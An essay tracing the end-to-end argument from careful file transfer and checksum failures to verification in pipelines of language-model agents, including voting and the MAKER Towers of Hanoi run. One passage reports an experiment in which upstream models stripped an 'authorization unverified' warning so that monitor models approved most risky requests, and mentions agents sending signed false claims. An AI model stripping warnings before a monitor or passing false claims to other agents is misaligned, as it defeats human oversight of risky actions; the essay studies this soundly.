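# The end-to-end argument as a principle for where verification belongs

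## The end-to-end argument and the file transfer it was made for

The end-to-end argument is a principle of computer system design about where to put a function, such as error detection, in a system made of several parts. The principle is to prefer the points where the work begins and where somebody finally uses the result over the parts in between. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in a paper for a 1981 conference in Paris and published a revised version in 1984. They wrote mainly about computer networks, but found the same reasoning in bank audits and airline reservations.

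In a network, the application is the program that does what a user wants done, such as copying a file, and the communication system carries its data. Many functions could go in either one, such as encryption, removing duplicate messages, putting messages in order and confirming delivery. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argued that such a function can "completely and correctly be implemented only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the two end points. They concluded that the communication system cannot provide the function by itself, and added in parentheses that an incomplete version there may still improve performance. A later textbook chapter, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *The Network as a System and as a System Component*, summarizes this as "The application knows best." The argument depends on premises about what the end points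 know and can test, and these premises are easy to accept in the case that Saltzer, Reed and Clark chose to begin with.

The idea was older than the paper. Saltzer and colleagues claimed no originality for their examples, and they traced one precedent to the 1950s, when systems analysts had to read and write files on large numbers of magnetic tape reels. The analysts repeatedly tried to build a "reliable tape subsystem", but every attempt failed because of flaky drives, unreliable operators and system crashes. Eventually each application had its own checks and recovery plan, and its programmers assumed that lower-level error detection would at best make those checks fail less often.

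Saltzer wrote the first version alone. His working draft of 17 April 1980, *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, 1980), already contains the central claim and the file transfer example almost word for word. A version then circulated among peers and friends before the conference, and some of the examples came from that exchange, as Reed (2009) recalled in a mailing list post, *Protocols breaking the end-to-end argument*. MIT's list of Saltzer's publications describes the changes made for the 1984 journal version as minor.

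### Careful file transfer

Saltzer and colleagues called their example "careful file transfer". The aim is to get a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk over a network, undamaged, although any part of the system may fail on the way. The application is the file transfer program, half of which runs on A and half on B. The transfer takes five steps.

1. On A, the transfer program asks the file system (the software that organises the disk) for the file, and receives it in blocks of a fixed size.
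2. The program passes the data to A's communication software, which cuts it into packets, the small units that a network carries one at a time.
3. The network moves the packets from A to B.
4. On B, communication software takes the data out of the packets and gives it to B's half of the transfer program.
5. B's half of the program asks B's file system to write the data to disk.

A careful designer, on their account, would worry about five threats:

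- A's disk may return wrong data, even though the file was correct when A first wrote it.
- Software on either machine may make a mistake while it copies the data from one place in memory to another. The culprit could be the file system, the transfer program or the communication software.
- The processor or the memory of either machine may suffer a momentary fault during the same copying.
- The network may lose a packet, change some of its bits or deliver it twice.
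- Either machine may crash partway through, with an unknown amount of the work done.

One response is to reinforce every step. The designer could keep duplicate copies, set time limits after which a step runs again, add redundant data that exposes errors, and make each part able to recover from a crash, until every threat on the list was improbable enough to ignore. Saltzer and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. First, only correct programs remove the threat of software mistakes, but they are hard to write, and the programmer of the file transfer does not write all the other software that has to be correct. Second, faults must already be fairly rare for the machines to be useful, so a brute-force measure such as doing everything three times seems wasteful.

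Their alternative keeps the five steps and adds a sixth at the end, which relies on a checksum, a short number computed from all the data in a file. Changing the data will very probably change the number. The crudest kind of checksum adds up the bytes (the eight-bit units in which computers store data), but swapping two bytes leaves the total unchanged. The Internet's own simple checksum has a related gap. In *error detection*, a message to a mailing list on Internet history, Auerbach (2020) passes on a colleague's observation that this checksum does not catch reversals of byte order. Saltzer and colleagues stipulated a checksum with enough redundancy to make the chance of an undetected error negligible.

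A's disk stores this checksum alongside the file. Once B has written its copy, B's half of the transfer program reads the copy back from disk into memory, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A, where the program compares it with the checksum of the original. If the two match, the program commits, declaring the transfer final. If they differ, an error occurred somewhere, and the program can retry the transfer from the beginning. When faults are rare, the first attempt normally succeeds, though a second or third is occasionally needed. Two or more failures on the same file suggest that some part of the system needs repair.

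B must read the file back from the disk, because a checksum computed on the data in memory before the write would miss any fault in the write itself. In Saltzer and Kaashoek's retelling, the originating site calculates its checksum from the file as it is stored there. If a program does that only at the moment of transfer, and the disk has already corrupted the file, the checksum will match the corrupted data and the transfer will deliver an exact copy of it. A checksum computed while the file was still good would also detect this corruption.

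The comparison works without anyone knowing which fault occurred. A bad read at A, a copying mistake on either machine and a lost packet all make the two numbers differ. A crash leaves the program with no matching number, so it does not commit.

Suppose the network's engineers make it perfectly reliable. They put a checksum on each packet, number the packets so that the receiver can spot missing or repeated ones, and resend whatever fails. Packets no longer vanish, change or arrive twice, which takes one item off the list of five. But A's disk can still return wrong data, the software on either machine can garble the file, the memory can introduce errors and the computers can crash. So the transfer program still needs its read-back and comparison. With those in place, it will not commit a damaged copy unless the checksums happen to match, however good or bad the network is. Saltzer and colleagues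 concluded that the extra effort in the network only makes retries less frequent. Fewer retries can make transfers much faster.

### The gateway at M.I.T.

The file transfer in the 1980 draft was hypothetical. By 1984, the paper also included a real case of files damaged in transit, under the heading "A too-real example".

M.I.T. had a system of several local networks joined by gateways, computers that receive packets from one network and send them out on another. The system used a packet checksum on every hop from one gateway to the next, on the assumption that the main danger was corruption of bits during transmission. Application programmers knew about the checksum and assumed that the network transmitted data reliably. They did not realise that the data was unprotected while it was inside a gateway.

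One gateway then developed an intermittent fault. As it copied data from its input buffer to its output buffer (the areas of memory where packets wait), it swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. A checksum on each hop could not detect this. In the usual arrangement, which Saltzer and Kaashoek describe, the receiving machine verifies the checksum when a packet comes off a link and then strips it, and the software for the next link adds a new one. The gateway swapped the bytes after the old checksum had been verified and before it computed the new one, so both checksums matched.

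One swap per million bytes is a nearly negligible risk for a single file on a single trip. If the swaps fell at random, a file of 50,000 bytes would have about a one in twenty chance of damage on each pass. But many of an operating system's source files, the text that its programmers write and edit, went through this gateway repeatedly. After twenty passes, the same file would have had nearly a two in three chance of containing a swap. Some of the source files did become corrupted, and their owners had to correct them by hand against old printed listings, which Saltzer and colleagues called "the ultimate end-to-end error check".

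Each party assumed that another had checked. The programmers relied on the network, and the network's designers had protected the links but assumed that data was safe inside the gateways. Every checksum along the route probably worked, but nobody had compared the file that arrived with the original.

The fault was odd, but faults of its type are common. Stone and Partridge, in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, examined two years of Internet traffic traces. TCP, the protocol that most Internet applications used for reliable delivery, has a checksum that the sending computer computes and the receiving computer verifies. Individual links have their own stronger checksum, the CRC, which should miss only about one error in 4 billion. They found that 1 packet in 30,000 failed the TCP checksum, even on links protected by a CRC. They analysed 100,000 of the failed packets and identified nearly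 100 different patterns of error. Practitioners tell similar stories. Stewart (2020), in *error detection*, recalled that people once thought the checksum in the link hardware was enough, then found that it did not cover network adapters, memory transfers or bad memory in routers. Auerbach was at the computer maker Sun when a file server that flipped bits undetected slowly damaged a source code repository. Sun generally ran its file service with checksums off at the time, for speed, and he reckons that the hours people lost to this one event outweighed everything the faster setting had ever saved.

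### Pipelines of agents

The file transfer is an early and very simple example of a pipeline, a series of stages in which each stage works on what the one before it produced. A handoff is the passing of a result or message from one stage to the next. The requirement is what the person or program using the pipeline needs to be true of the result. For the transfer, the requirement is that B's disk should hold the same bytes as the original file. An end is a point where the requirement originates or where someone accepts the result and uses it.

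An end check tests the final result against the original requirement before anyone accepts the result. Reading the file back from B's disk and comparing checksums is an end check. An intermediate check tests the output of one stage or link between the ends, as the checksum on each hop between gateways did. The owners of the source files did eventually test the final result against what they had wanted, but by then the damaged files were already in place.

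The stages of a pipeline can also be agents, which are language models that take steps towards a goal and can use tools such as a web browser or a payment service. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for verifiable messages between agents, describes how agents increasingly work in teams. For example, a planning agent delegates to a coding agent, or a research agent passes its findings to a writing agent. In one *PCM* example, an agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81, and the second agent has to decide whether to believe the message. A digital signature would not settle this, because a lying agent can sign a false message with its own key. Like a checksum on one hop, the signature covers only part of what the receiver needs to know. *PCM* points out that if the second agent accepts a false claim, the claim becomes a premise for every later agent.

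Warnings can also be lost on the way. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model summarised a note, a second compressed it for storage in memory, and a third, the monitor, decided whether to approve a request. A mark on the note showed that the request's authorization was unverified. Monitors that received the mark intact approved almost none of the risky requests. The first two models often shortened the note to a bare statement that authorization existed, and after it had passed through them, the three monitors tested approved between 57 and 81 percent of the risky requests. The monitor was in much the same position as the programmers at M.I.T., who had good reason to trust the links but could not see what happened inside the gateway.

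In the file transfer, it is fairly obvious who should make the end check, because one program runs at both ends and has the original checksum to compare against. In a pipeline of agents, it is less clear which stage must verify the result. The candidates are the agent that did the work, the agent that receives it, a reviewing agent in the middle, the last agent before the result goes out, and the person who asked for it. Each could also assume, with some justification, that one of the others has already checked.

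## The argument, premise by premise

The file transfer makes the end-to-end argument look like one obvious step, because everything the argument relies on happens to be true of it. In other systems some of it may be false, so it helps to write the premises out. Saltzer and colleagues did not list them, but their reasoning uses five:

1. The requirement spans the whole path. Whoever copies the file needs the bytes on B's disk to be right, and every disk, program and wire that handles the file can affect that.
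2. Each intermediate check covers only its own segment of the path, and there are gaps between the segments.
3. An end can test the final result against the requirement.
4. A failed attempt does no harm, and the program can repeat it.
5. The end is itself reliable, and the people who depend on the result can trust it.

### Two conclusions

Premises 1 and 2 make an end check necessary. Even if every intermediate check has passed, a fault may have occurred in one of the gaps, and because the requirement spans the whole path, that fault may have made the result wrong. Anyone who wants to know whether the result is right therefore has to test the result itself.

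The step fails if the requirement is local. Saltzer and colleagues mention a designer who wants to stop misbehaving programs from leaking information from the system. Encrypting all data as it enters the network helps with this, and the network can do it alone. It does not help an application check whether a message is authentic, because authenticity has to hold all the way from one application to the other.

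The argument needs the other three premises to show that an end check would work, since premises 1 and 2 do not imply it. If the end can test the result, it can detect a wrong one. If a failed attempt does no harm, the program loses only time by rejecting a wrong result and can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If the end is reliable, the program can trust a check that passes. In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal point out that the 1984 paper explicitly describes the network as unreliable but only implicitly assumes that the computers at the ends are reliable and trust each other. They add that a computer could deliberately corrupt a file and return the checksum of the correct version. The comparison would then succeed even though the copy was damaged.

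With premises 3 to 5 in place, the end check is sufficient: the program commits only correct results, whatever happened on the way.

The claim that intermediate checks are "only optimizations" is stronger than either conclusion, and it needs all five premises. If the end cannot detect some kind of error, an intermediate check that catches it may be the only protection against it. If a failed attempt does damage, an intermediate check may prevent that damage. If the end is unreliable, a check elsewhere may catch errors that the end would have let through. The need for premises 1 and 2 is less obvious. If the intermediate checks had no gaps, together they would catch every error, and the designer could just as well keep them and drop the end check.

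The popular version of the argument confuses necessity with sufficiency. One online summary of the paper by Saltzer and colleagues describes any attempt by a subsystem to ensure reliable delivery as "wasted effort", and the application's own check as the only way to guarantee correctness. This confusion comes partly from the original paper. In the body, Saltzer and colleagues grant that work at the lower levels can matter a great deal for speed, and say only that a lower level "may be wasting its effort", but in the abstract they state flatly that low-level mechanisms are justified "only as performance enhancements". The confusion does little harm in a file transfer, where all five premises hold. In a system where only premises 1 and 2 hold, a designer who had learned the popular version would correctly add an end check, but would then feel free to remove the intermediate checks, which might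 be a serious mistake.

### How much falls into the gaps

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the M.I.T. gateway is only one case. Stone and Partridge could measure the gaps in the CRC's protection because the CRC covers one link at a time, while the TCP checksum covers the whole trip between two computers. If a packet arrives with a good CRC and a bad TCP checksum, something almost certainly damaged it where no CRC was protecting it.

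Even if the links had corrupted every packet, the CRC should have let only about 1 in 4 billion through. Stone and Partridge found a failure rate of 1 packet in 30,000, which is more than 100,000 times higher. Weak link checks can't plausibly account for a difference that large, and Stone and Partridge concluded that errors occur at all levels of the network. Their categories of error explained only about half of the failures. The traffic dates from around the turn of the century, so the exact rate is a poor guide to present-day equipment, but the reason for the gap still applies, because a check on a link cannot cover what happens to the data off the link.

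Some machines were far worse than average. Stone (2001), in *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?*, quotes Partridge's recollection that a few systems in the study corrupted on the order of 1 packet in 100. Bad network adapters damaged the data after the computer had computed the TCP checksum but before the adapter computed the CRC, so the CRC covered data that was already corrupted.

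Later cases have the same structure. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (2015) describes an incident at Twitter in which corrupt data got into a cache, which keeps data in memory for quick reuse. A faulty switch, a device that forwards packets within a local network, appeared to be corrupting packets. Switches recalculate the CRC, so the CRC does not detect corruption that the switch itself introduces. Most of the bad packets were dropped, but the engineers hypothesized that an occasional one also had a valid TCP checksum by chance. Replacing the switch did not end the problem, because the bad data stayed in the cache until someone cleared it. An update to the account adds that a bug in the operating system's kernel also contributed.

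An end check can reveal unsuspected problems of this kind. In *The TCP and UDP checksum algorithm may soon need updating*, Levine gives a second-hand report of a group that sends large numbers of 4-gigabyte files. When the group began to verify a checksum for each file, it found that about 20 percent had arrived corrupted. Levine's message doesn't identify the cause. But a file of that size fills nearly three million ordinary packets, so even a very small chance of undetected damage to each packet can corrupt a noticeable share of the files.

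### Email and the chain of careful steps

One could accept all this and still blame the gaps on poor workmanship. Perhaps if engineers built every segment carefully and made each begin where the last one ended, the whole would be reliable and nobody would need an end check.

This is more or less how email works, as Clark and Blumenthal describe it. A message passes through a server on the sender's side and another on the receiver's side before it reaches the receiver. The designers put servers in between because the sender and the receiver might never be online at the same time. Any of the servers might lose the message, and the receiver does not send a confirmation back to the sender. The designers expected each server to be very reliable, so they thought end-to-end confirmation was unnecessary. Later additions let users check that a message is intact and authentic, but they do not assure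 delivery, and few people use them.

The objection is a good one because it shows that premise 2 is a matter of degree. If each of the three transfers loses 1 message in 100,000, the whole path loses about 3 in 100,000, and few correspondents would go to any trouble to detect that. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, gives a similar explanation of why most applications leave error checking to TCP, although TCP's check doesn't extend to the disk. Application programmers don't want to write a reliable transfer protocol, and reading a file back doubles the disk access at the destination. Errors inside a single computer are usually so rare that the extra check would help little.

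Clark and Blumenthal also supply the best reply. A woman who had volunteered in Africa for two years told them that she had to use a mail server there that often crashed or lost messages. Its users began to put a sequence number in each subject line, and recipients acknowledged the numbers by return email. They built an end check by hand on top of a system whose designers had decided that it didn't need one. The users could not move to a better server because of their provider's policies and prices.

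The users had no reason to believe that every step was careful. Moors observes that an application can assess the reliability of its own computer fairly easily, but has much more difficulty assessing the intermediaries that its data passes through. The M.I.T. programmers, who thought their network was a chain of careful steps, had the same difficulty. So the necessity claim needs a qualification. An end check is necessary for anyone who needs more assurance than they have grounds to expect from the chain. Since a chain can deteriorate unnoticed, those grounds have to come from either an occasional test of the whole path or users' complaints about missing mail.

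### What a check can guarantee

Moors has a different objection, to the words "completely and correctly". Two applications can provide complete secrecy by using a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Nobody without the key has enough information to recover the message. Moors argues that they cannot guarantee integrity, meaning that the data has not changed, with the same certainty. An integrity check adds redundant information to the data and tests at the other end whether the two still match, but some alterations will always produce data that passes. A 32-bit checksum, for example, has about 4.3 billion possible values. There are far more possible files than that, so many different files must share a value.

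This is correct, and Saltzer and colleagues partly conceded it when they asked for a checksum that made the chance of an undetected error "acceptably negligible". But most of the argument still holds, because "guarantee" can refer to either a check's coverage or its strength. Coverage is how much of the path the check covers. An end check can have complete coverage, and Moors agrees that it makes sense to speak of integrity over the complete path. Strength is how unlikely the check is to pass a wrong result (a false acceptance), and it always falls short of certainty. The checksums on the M.I.T. links may have been very strong, but strengthening them would not have extended their coverage to the inside of the gateway.

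A little arithmetic shows what kind of guarantee remains. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt produces a wrong result, and *ε* the chance that the end check passes a wrong result. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- The result is right and the program accepts it, with probability 1 − *q*.
- The result is wrong and the program accepts it, with probability *qε*.
- The result is wrong and the program rejects it, with probability *q*(1 − *ε*), and tries again.

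If attempts are independent and the program retries until it accepts something, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

*qε* / (1 − *q* + *qε*).

If 20 percent of files are corrupted, as in Levine's example, and the check misses 1 error in 4 billion, then about 1 in 16 billion accepted files is corrupted. For most purposes, that is close enough to call a guarantee.

However, *ε* depends on which errors occur. A checksum that only adds up the bytes has a tiny *ε* for some kinds of damage but an *ε* of exactly 1 for two swapped bytes, so it would have missed the faulty gateway's errors. Working from errors they had observed, Stone and Partridge estimated in their abstract for the conference programme that the TCP checksum would miss an error in roughly 1 in 200 million packets. The formula also shows that when *ε* is not negligible, anything that lowers *q* lowers the share of wrong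 results that get accepted. The claim that better networks have no effect on correctness is therefore a good approximation only when the end check is strong.

### Receipts and duplicates

The argument takes the same form for functions that involve no checksum. Saltzer and colleagues thought that its oldest and best-known use concerned delivery receipts. The ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet, returned a packet called "Request For Next Message" to the sender whenever it delivered a message. These packets were useful for controlling congestion, because at first the network would not accept another message for the same destination until the previous receipt had come back. Controlling congestion was a task within the network, and the network's own receipt was enough for it.

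The receipts were of little use to applications. An application that sends a request needs confirmation that the receiving application acted on it, but a receipt shows only that the message reached the destination computer. Any number of things can go wrong after the message arrives and before the action is complete, so only the receiving application can report whether it carried out the request.

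To get around this, Saltzer and colleagues considered having the destination computer guarantee, when it accepts a message, that the application will act on it. They thought this would work for some applications. It may not be enough where the application might refuse the request, since the sender then needs to know about the refusal. It also fails where one computer should act only if several others succeed in their own parts of a job. In that case the computers need a two-phase commit protocol, in which all of them report that they are ready before any makes its change final.

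A network can suppress only the duplicate messages that it creates itself. When it resends a message that has not been acknowledged, it sometimes delivers the message twice, and it can detect and remove the extra copy. But applications also create duplicates. A user who gets no response from a remote computer may log in again, and a program recovering from a crash may repeat a request whose acknowledgement was merely late. The network cannot distinguish these duplicates from new messages, so only the application can recognise them. The method the application uses to do this will also catch the network's duplicates.

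Saltzer and colleagues reported applying this reasoning in SWALLOW, a system for storing data across several computers. Every write request in SWALLOW specifies an object and its version, which is enough for the storage computer to detect a repeated write. A repeated read request is harmless because the requester can discard the second answer. The underlying message system therefore did not need to suppress duplicates. It also did not acknowledge delivery, which halved the number of messages.

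Premise 4 connects the two functions. When no "I did it" comes back, the sender cannot tell whether the request or only the reply was lost, so it naturally sends the request again. If the request changes something, resending it is harmless only if the receiver can recognise the repeat. The file transfer doesn't have this problem, because writing the same file twice leaves the same file on the disk.

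### The narrow and the broad version

The premises so far come from the argument Reed, Saltzer and Clark made in 1984. Their 1998 paper, *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments*, states it differently while discussing active networking, a proposal to attach small programs to packets and run them inside the network. It says that a network layer, meaning one level of the system that provides services to the levels above, should carry out a function "only if it is needed by all clients of that layer", and only if the layer can implement it completely.

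Van Schewick (2010), in *Do we need a new generativity principle?*, calls the 1984 statement the narrow version and the 1998 statement the broad version, which she describes as much more restrictive. For example, the narrow version allows a network to resend lost packets on each hop to improve performance, even though this does not make the transfer reliable from end to end. The broad version rules this out by default, partly because some applications don't need it, such as live phone calls, where a short dropout is less disruptive than a delay.

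Van Schewick notes that the authors never drew attention to the change, and she attributes some of the confusion about the argument to two principles sharing one name. Reed saw more continuity. In *Protocols breaking the end-to-end argument* he wrote that the later paper "refines the point we made in the first paper". The 1984 text gives him some support, since it already included the objection that a low-level function burdens applications that don't need it. But in 1984 this burden was one consideration among others, and by 1998 avoiding it had become part of the rule. Van Schewick's distinction seems worth keeping because the two rules lead to different conclusions about the same network.

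The broad version also rests on different grounds. Reed and colleagues argued that building complex functions into a network suits it to one set of uses and makes others, which nobody can predict, harder to support. Had the Internet's designers optimised it for telephone-style connections, they wrote, it would never have allowed the experiments that led to the World Wide Web. This argument needs a further premise, that many users with different and partly unknown needs share the same layer. It does not depend on whether any particular result is correct. A pipeline built for a single job has no other users to protect, so the broad version provides no reason to remove a check from the middle of it.

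Even the broad version can allow security functions inside the network. Van Schewick made this point in reply to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who, as she reads him, took end-to-end theory to rule them out. She argued that the principle applies to one function at a time. If only the network can identify and stop a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, the principle allows that defence in the network.

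Reed and colleagues gave an exception of their own, which bears directly on premise 5. Kerberos is a system that lets computers verify who is contacting them. It needs replay prevention, which stops an attacker from reusing a recorded valid message. Applications were in the right place to do this check, but experience with version 4 showed that few application programmers understood how to do it correctly, so version 5 moved it into the shared interface that their programs call. Reed and colleagues remarked on how few such examples had turned up in twenty years.

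## When an intermediate check only saves work

Errors accumulate along a pipeline. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the example of three agents in a chain, each right 85 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the final answer is right only about 61 percent of the time. A good end check will reject the wrong answers and retries will eventually produce a right one, but the number of retries rises steeply as the pipeline gets longer. Intermediate checks can reduce that number. The calculations below show how much work they save, and when they also make the accepted results more trustworthy. Apart from figures with a named source, the calculations use invented failure rates.

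### With a perfect end check

Suppose a job has *n* steps, each right with probability *p* independently of the others, and the end check never makes a mistake. With only the end check, the program does all *n* steps before it learns that one of them was wrong, and then it has to start again. A whole run is right with probability *p*ⁿ, so a right one takes 1/*p*ⁿ runs on average, and the average cost in steps is

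*n* / *p*ⁿ.

If a perfect check follows each step, the program repeats only the step that failed. Each step then takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the cost falls to

*n* / *p*.

Both designs deliver the same right result, so here the intermediate checks only save work.

Saltzer and colleagues imagined a network that drops one message in every hundred. They observed that if the sender resends the whole file after each failure, the expected time to send it grows exponentially with its length. A file of 100 packets takes about 273 packet sends on average this way, against 101 if the sender repeats only the lost packets. A file of 1,000 packets takes about 23 million sends, against 1,010. At one millisecond per packet, that is about six and a half hours instead of one second.

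Even when they save this much work, the intermediate checks don't affect correctness, because neither design ever accepts a damaged file. But Saltzer and colleagues also claimed that a more reliable network has "no effect on inevitability or correctness of the outcome", and the outcome is inevitable only if the sender has unlimited time. Without the intermediate checks, a sender limited to 100 attempts at the 1,000-packet file has less than half a percent chance of getting it across, so for this sender the checks determine whether the transfer is likely to succeed.

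The endpoints can save this work themselves, without checking every packet. Saltzer and colleagues suggested that the receiving program could periodically compute a checksum on the part of the file that had arrived so far, and the sender could resend any bad portion. Checking in blocks of *b* packets takes *n*/*p*ᵇ sends, or about 1,106 for the 1,000-packet file in blocks of ten. They concluded that the end-to-end argument doesn't determine where to put these early checks. The network can correct a failure sooner, hop by hop, but then every application bears the overhead.

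The early checks don't have to be very good either. If the network's resends reduce the loss to 1 packet in 100,000, the 1,000-packet file arrives whole 99 percent of the time, and retries of the whole file add about 1 percent to the work. Any further improvement can save at most that 1 percent. Saltzer and colleagues recommended starting with whatever reliability takes little effort to provide, then seeing whether the remaining errors cause a tolerable number of retries.

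Checks also take work. If each one takes as much work as *c* steps, checking every step brings the total to *n*(1 + *c*)/*p*, which saves work only if 1 + *c* is less than 1/*p*ⁿ⁻¹. For 100 packets and a loss of 1 in 100, a check saves work if it takes less than the work of sending about 1.7 packets. For a job of ten steps that each fail once in a thousand times, it must take less than 1 percent of the work of a step. An agent that reviewed each step would almost certainly use more than that, so the designer would do better to rely on the end check alone.

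### With an end check that misses some errors

Few real end checks are perfect. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each wrong 5 percent of the time, and the end check cannot detect a tenth of the errors. If the check detects any error, it rejects the whole run and the program starts again. Retries are independent.

Each step is then right with probability 0.95, visibly wrong with probability 0.045 and invisibly wrong with probability 0.005. The end check accepts a run if no step is visibly wrong, which happens with probability 0.955²⁰, or 39.8 percent. All 20 steps are right with probability 0.95²⁰, or 35.8 percent. The remaining 4.0 percent are false acceptances, about a tenth of all accepted runs. The table adds several kinds of intermediate check, each of which repeats a step until it passes.

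| Checks | Accepted results that are wrong | Average work, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 20 |
| End check only | 10.0% | 50 |
| End check, plus intermediate checks that catch half the visible errors | 10.0% | 33 |
| End check, plus intermediate checks that catch all the visible errors | 10.0% | 21 |
| The same, but also catching half the invisible errors | 5.1% | 21 |

Catching visible errors early more than halves the work but leaves the share of wrong results exactly where it was. To see why, let *v* be the chance that a step is visibly wrong and *u* the chance that it is invisibly wrong. Suppose the intermediate check catches a fraction *a* of the visible errors and a fraction *b* of the invisible ones. The share of accepted results that are right is then

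[*p* / (*p* + (1 − *b*)*u*)]ⁿ,

and the average work is

*n* *D*ⁿ⁻¹ / (*p* + (1 − *b*)*u*)ⁿ, where *D* = *p* + (1 − *a*)*v* + (1 − *b*)*u*.

The fraction *a* appears only in the formula for work. So an intermediate check adds protection only if it catches errors that the end check would miss. If it misses all of those errors too, it can still save a great deal of work, but the accepted results are no more reliable than they would be without it.

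This is consistent with the earlier formula for the share of accepted results that are wrong, *qε*/(1 − *q* + *qε*), where *q* is the chance that an attempt is wrong and *ε* is the chance that the end check passes a wrong one. Intermediate checks that catch every visible error lower *q* from 64 percent to 10 percent, which by itself would lower the share. But they also raise *ε* from about 6 percent to 100 percent, because the only errors left are ones the end check can't detect, and the two effects cancel exactly. Making fewer errors in the first place does lower the share. If each step had half as many errors of both kinds, *ε* would hardly change and only about 5 percent of accepted results would be wrong.

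A check's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Suppose the intermediate checks catch 90 percent of errors, as the end check does. If both miss the same errors, 10.0 percent of accepted results are wrong, but if they miss errors at random and independently, the figure is about 1.0 percent.

The example leaves out false alarms, which can do some harm. If the intermediate checks caught every visible error and passed every invisible one, but also rejected 10 percent of right steps, the share of wrong results would rise to about 11 percent.

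### When the same mistake comes back

All of this assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the last. Suppose instead that one step in a hundred is impossible for the worker, and that the worker gets the other steps wrong about 4 percent of the time. The average error rate is still 5 percent, and the end check still misses a tenth of the errors. But about 18 percent of 20-step jobs contain at least one impossible step. If the program retries until the end check accepts something, every one of those jobs ends in a wrong result, because the program keeps going until the worker makes an error that the check misses.

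About 25 percent of accepted results are then wrong, compared with 10 percent under independence. Only 10 percent of the runs accepted at the first attempt are wrong, so the extra false acceptances come from the retries. Intermediate checks that catch only the visible errors don't change the 25 percent, though they show which step keeps failing. Limiting retries would help, and it fits Saltzer and colleagues' advice to treat repeated failure as a sign that something needs repair.

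Language models often repeat themselves. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which models stood in for individual voters, with five runs for each voter. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served groups.

Switching to a different model may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting provided no way to identify the right answer.

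A vote is an intermediate check that doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. Several workers do the same step, and the program takes the most common result. It can't catch an error that most of the workers share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine workers and an occasional shared failure that changes everyone's error rate at once. If each worker normally errs 5 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 33 times in a million. If a shared failure also occurs in 1 percent of cases and raises each worker's error rate to 90 percent, the majority is wrong about 10,000 times in a million.

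More voters would not fix that. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), as a committee grows, its error approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If voters do worse than usual but are still right more than half the time, voting still converges on the truth, but more slowly. Correlation between voters also slows convergence. *Odds Law* calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters reduce the randomness in the vote no more than about ten independent ones would. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also finds an error that large committees do not remove, using a model calibrated on the votes of 28 language models.

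However, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a panel of different models can choose answers more accurately than repeated samples from one model of similar ability, but only to the extent that the panel's errors are less correlated.

### A million steps

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) got a language model to make all of them without a mistake.

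Their system, MAKER, assigns each move to a separate agent. The agent sees the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system collects answers for a step until one of them is three votes ahead of any other, then passes the winner on. If an answer is right with probability *p*, and the right answer competes against a single wrong one, it wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

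1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

Meyerson and colleagues observed error rates on the order of 1 in 1,000 for short responses from gpt-4.1-mini. At that rate, a voting lead of three leaves about one wrong step in a billion, or a 0.1 percent chance of any error in the whole run. Without voting, which is an intermediate check, a perfect end check with retries from the beginning would need more than 10⁴⁵⁵ runs on average, which is impossible in practice.

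The voting was also fairly cheap. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only a little faster than the number of steps. The run needed at least three responses per step, or more than 3 million calls to the model, and the few steps that needed more added almost nothing to the total. The researchers estimated that using this small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. Giving each agent several moves would have been much more expensive, because whole sequences of moves would have to match to count as the same vote.

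The formula assumes independent errors. In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, the errors clustered. If they had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but this happened on many more steps when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) were wrong about 10 percent of the time. MAKER therefore discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and asked again, which reduced the clustering.

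One step still took 18 rounds of voting. In the published wrong answers, the model treated disk 14, the bottom disk on the third peg, as the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer eventually won, and further samples increased its lead. The step was unusually hard, but the model was still more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the same wrong one.

The result depends on a plan that was known in advance. The prompt told every agent to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, which let them measure the error rate before the full run. They say they tested only the ability to carry out instructions, not the insight needed to devise them. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, likewise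 describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

Votes on single steps cannot detect a flaw in the plan. The strategy in the prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the same instructions would move the stack to the second peg instead of the third. Every agent could follow them perfectly, and every vote could be unanimous. Only a check of the final position against the goal would reveal the mistake.

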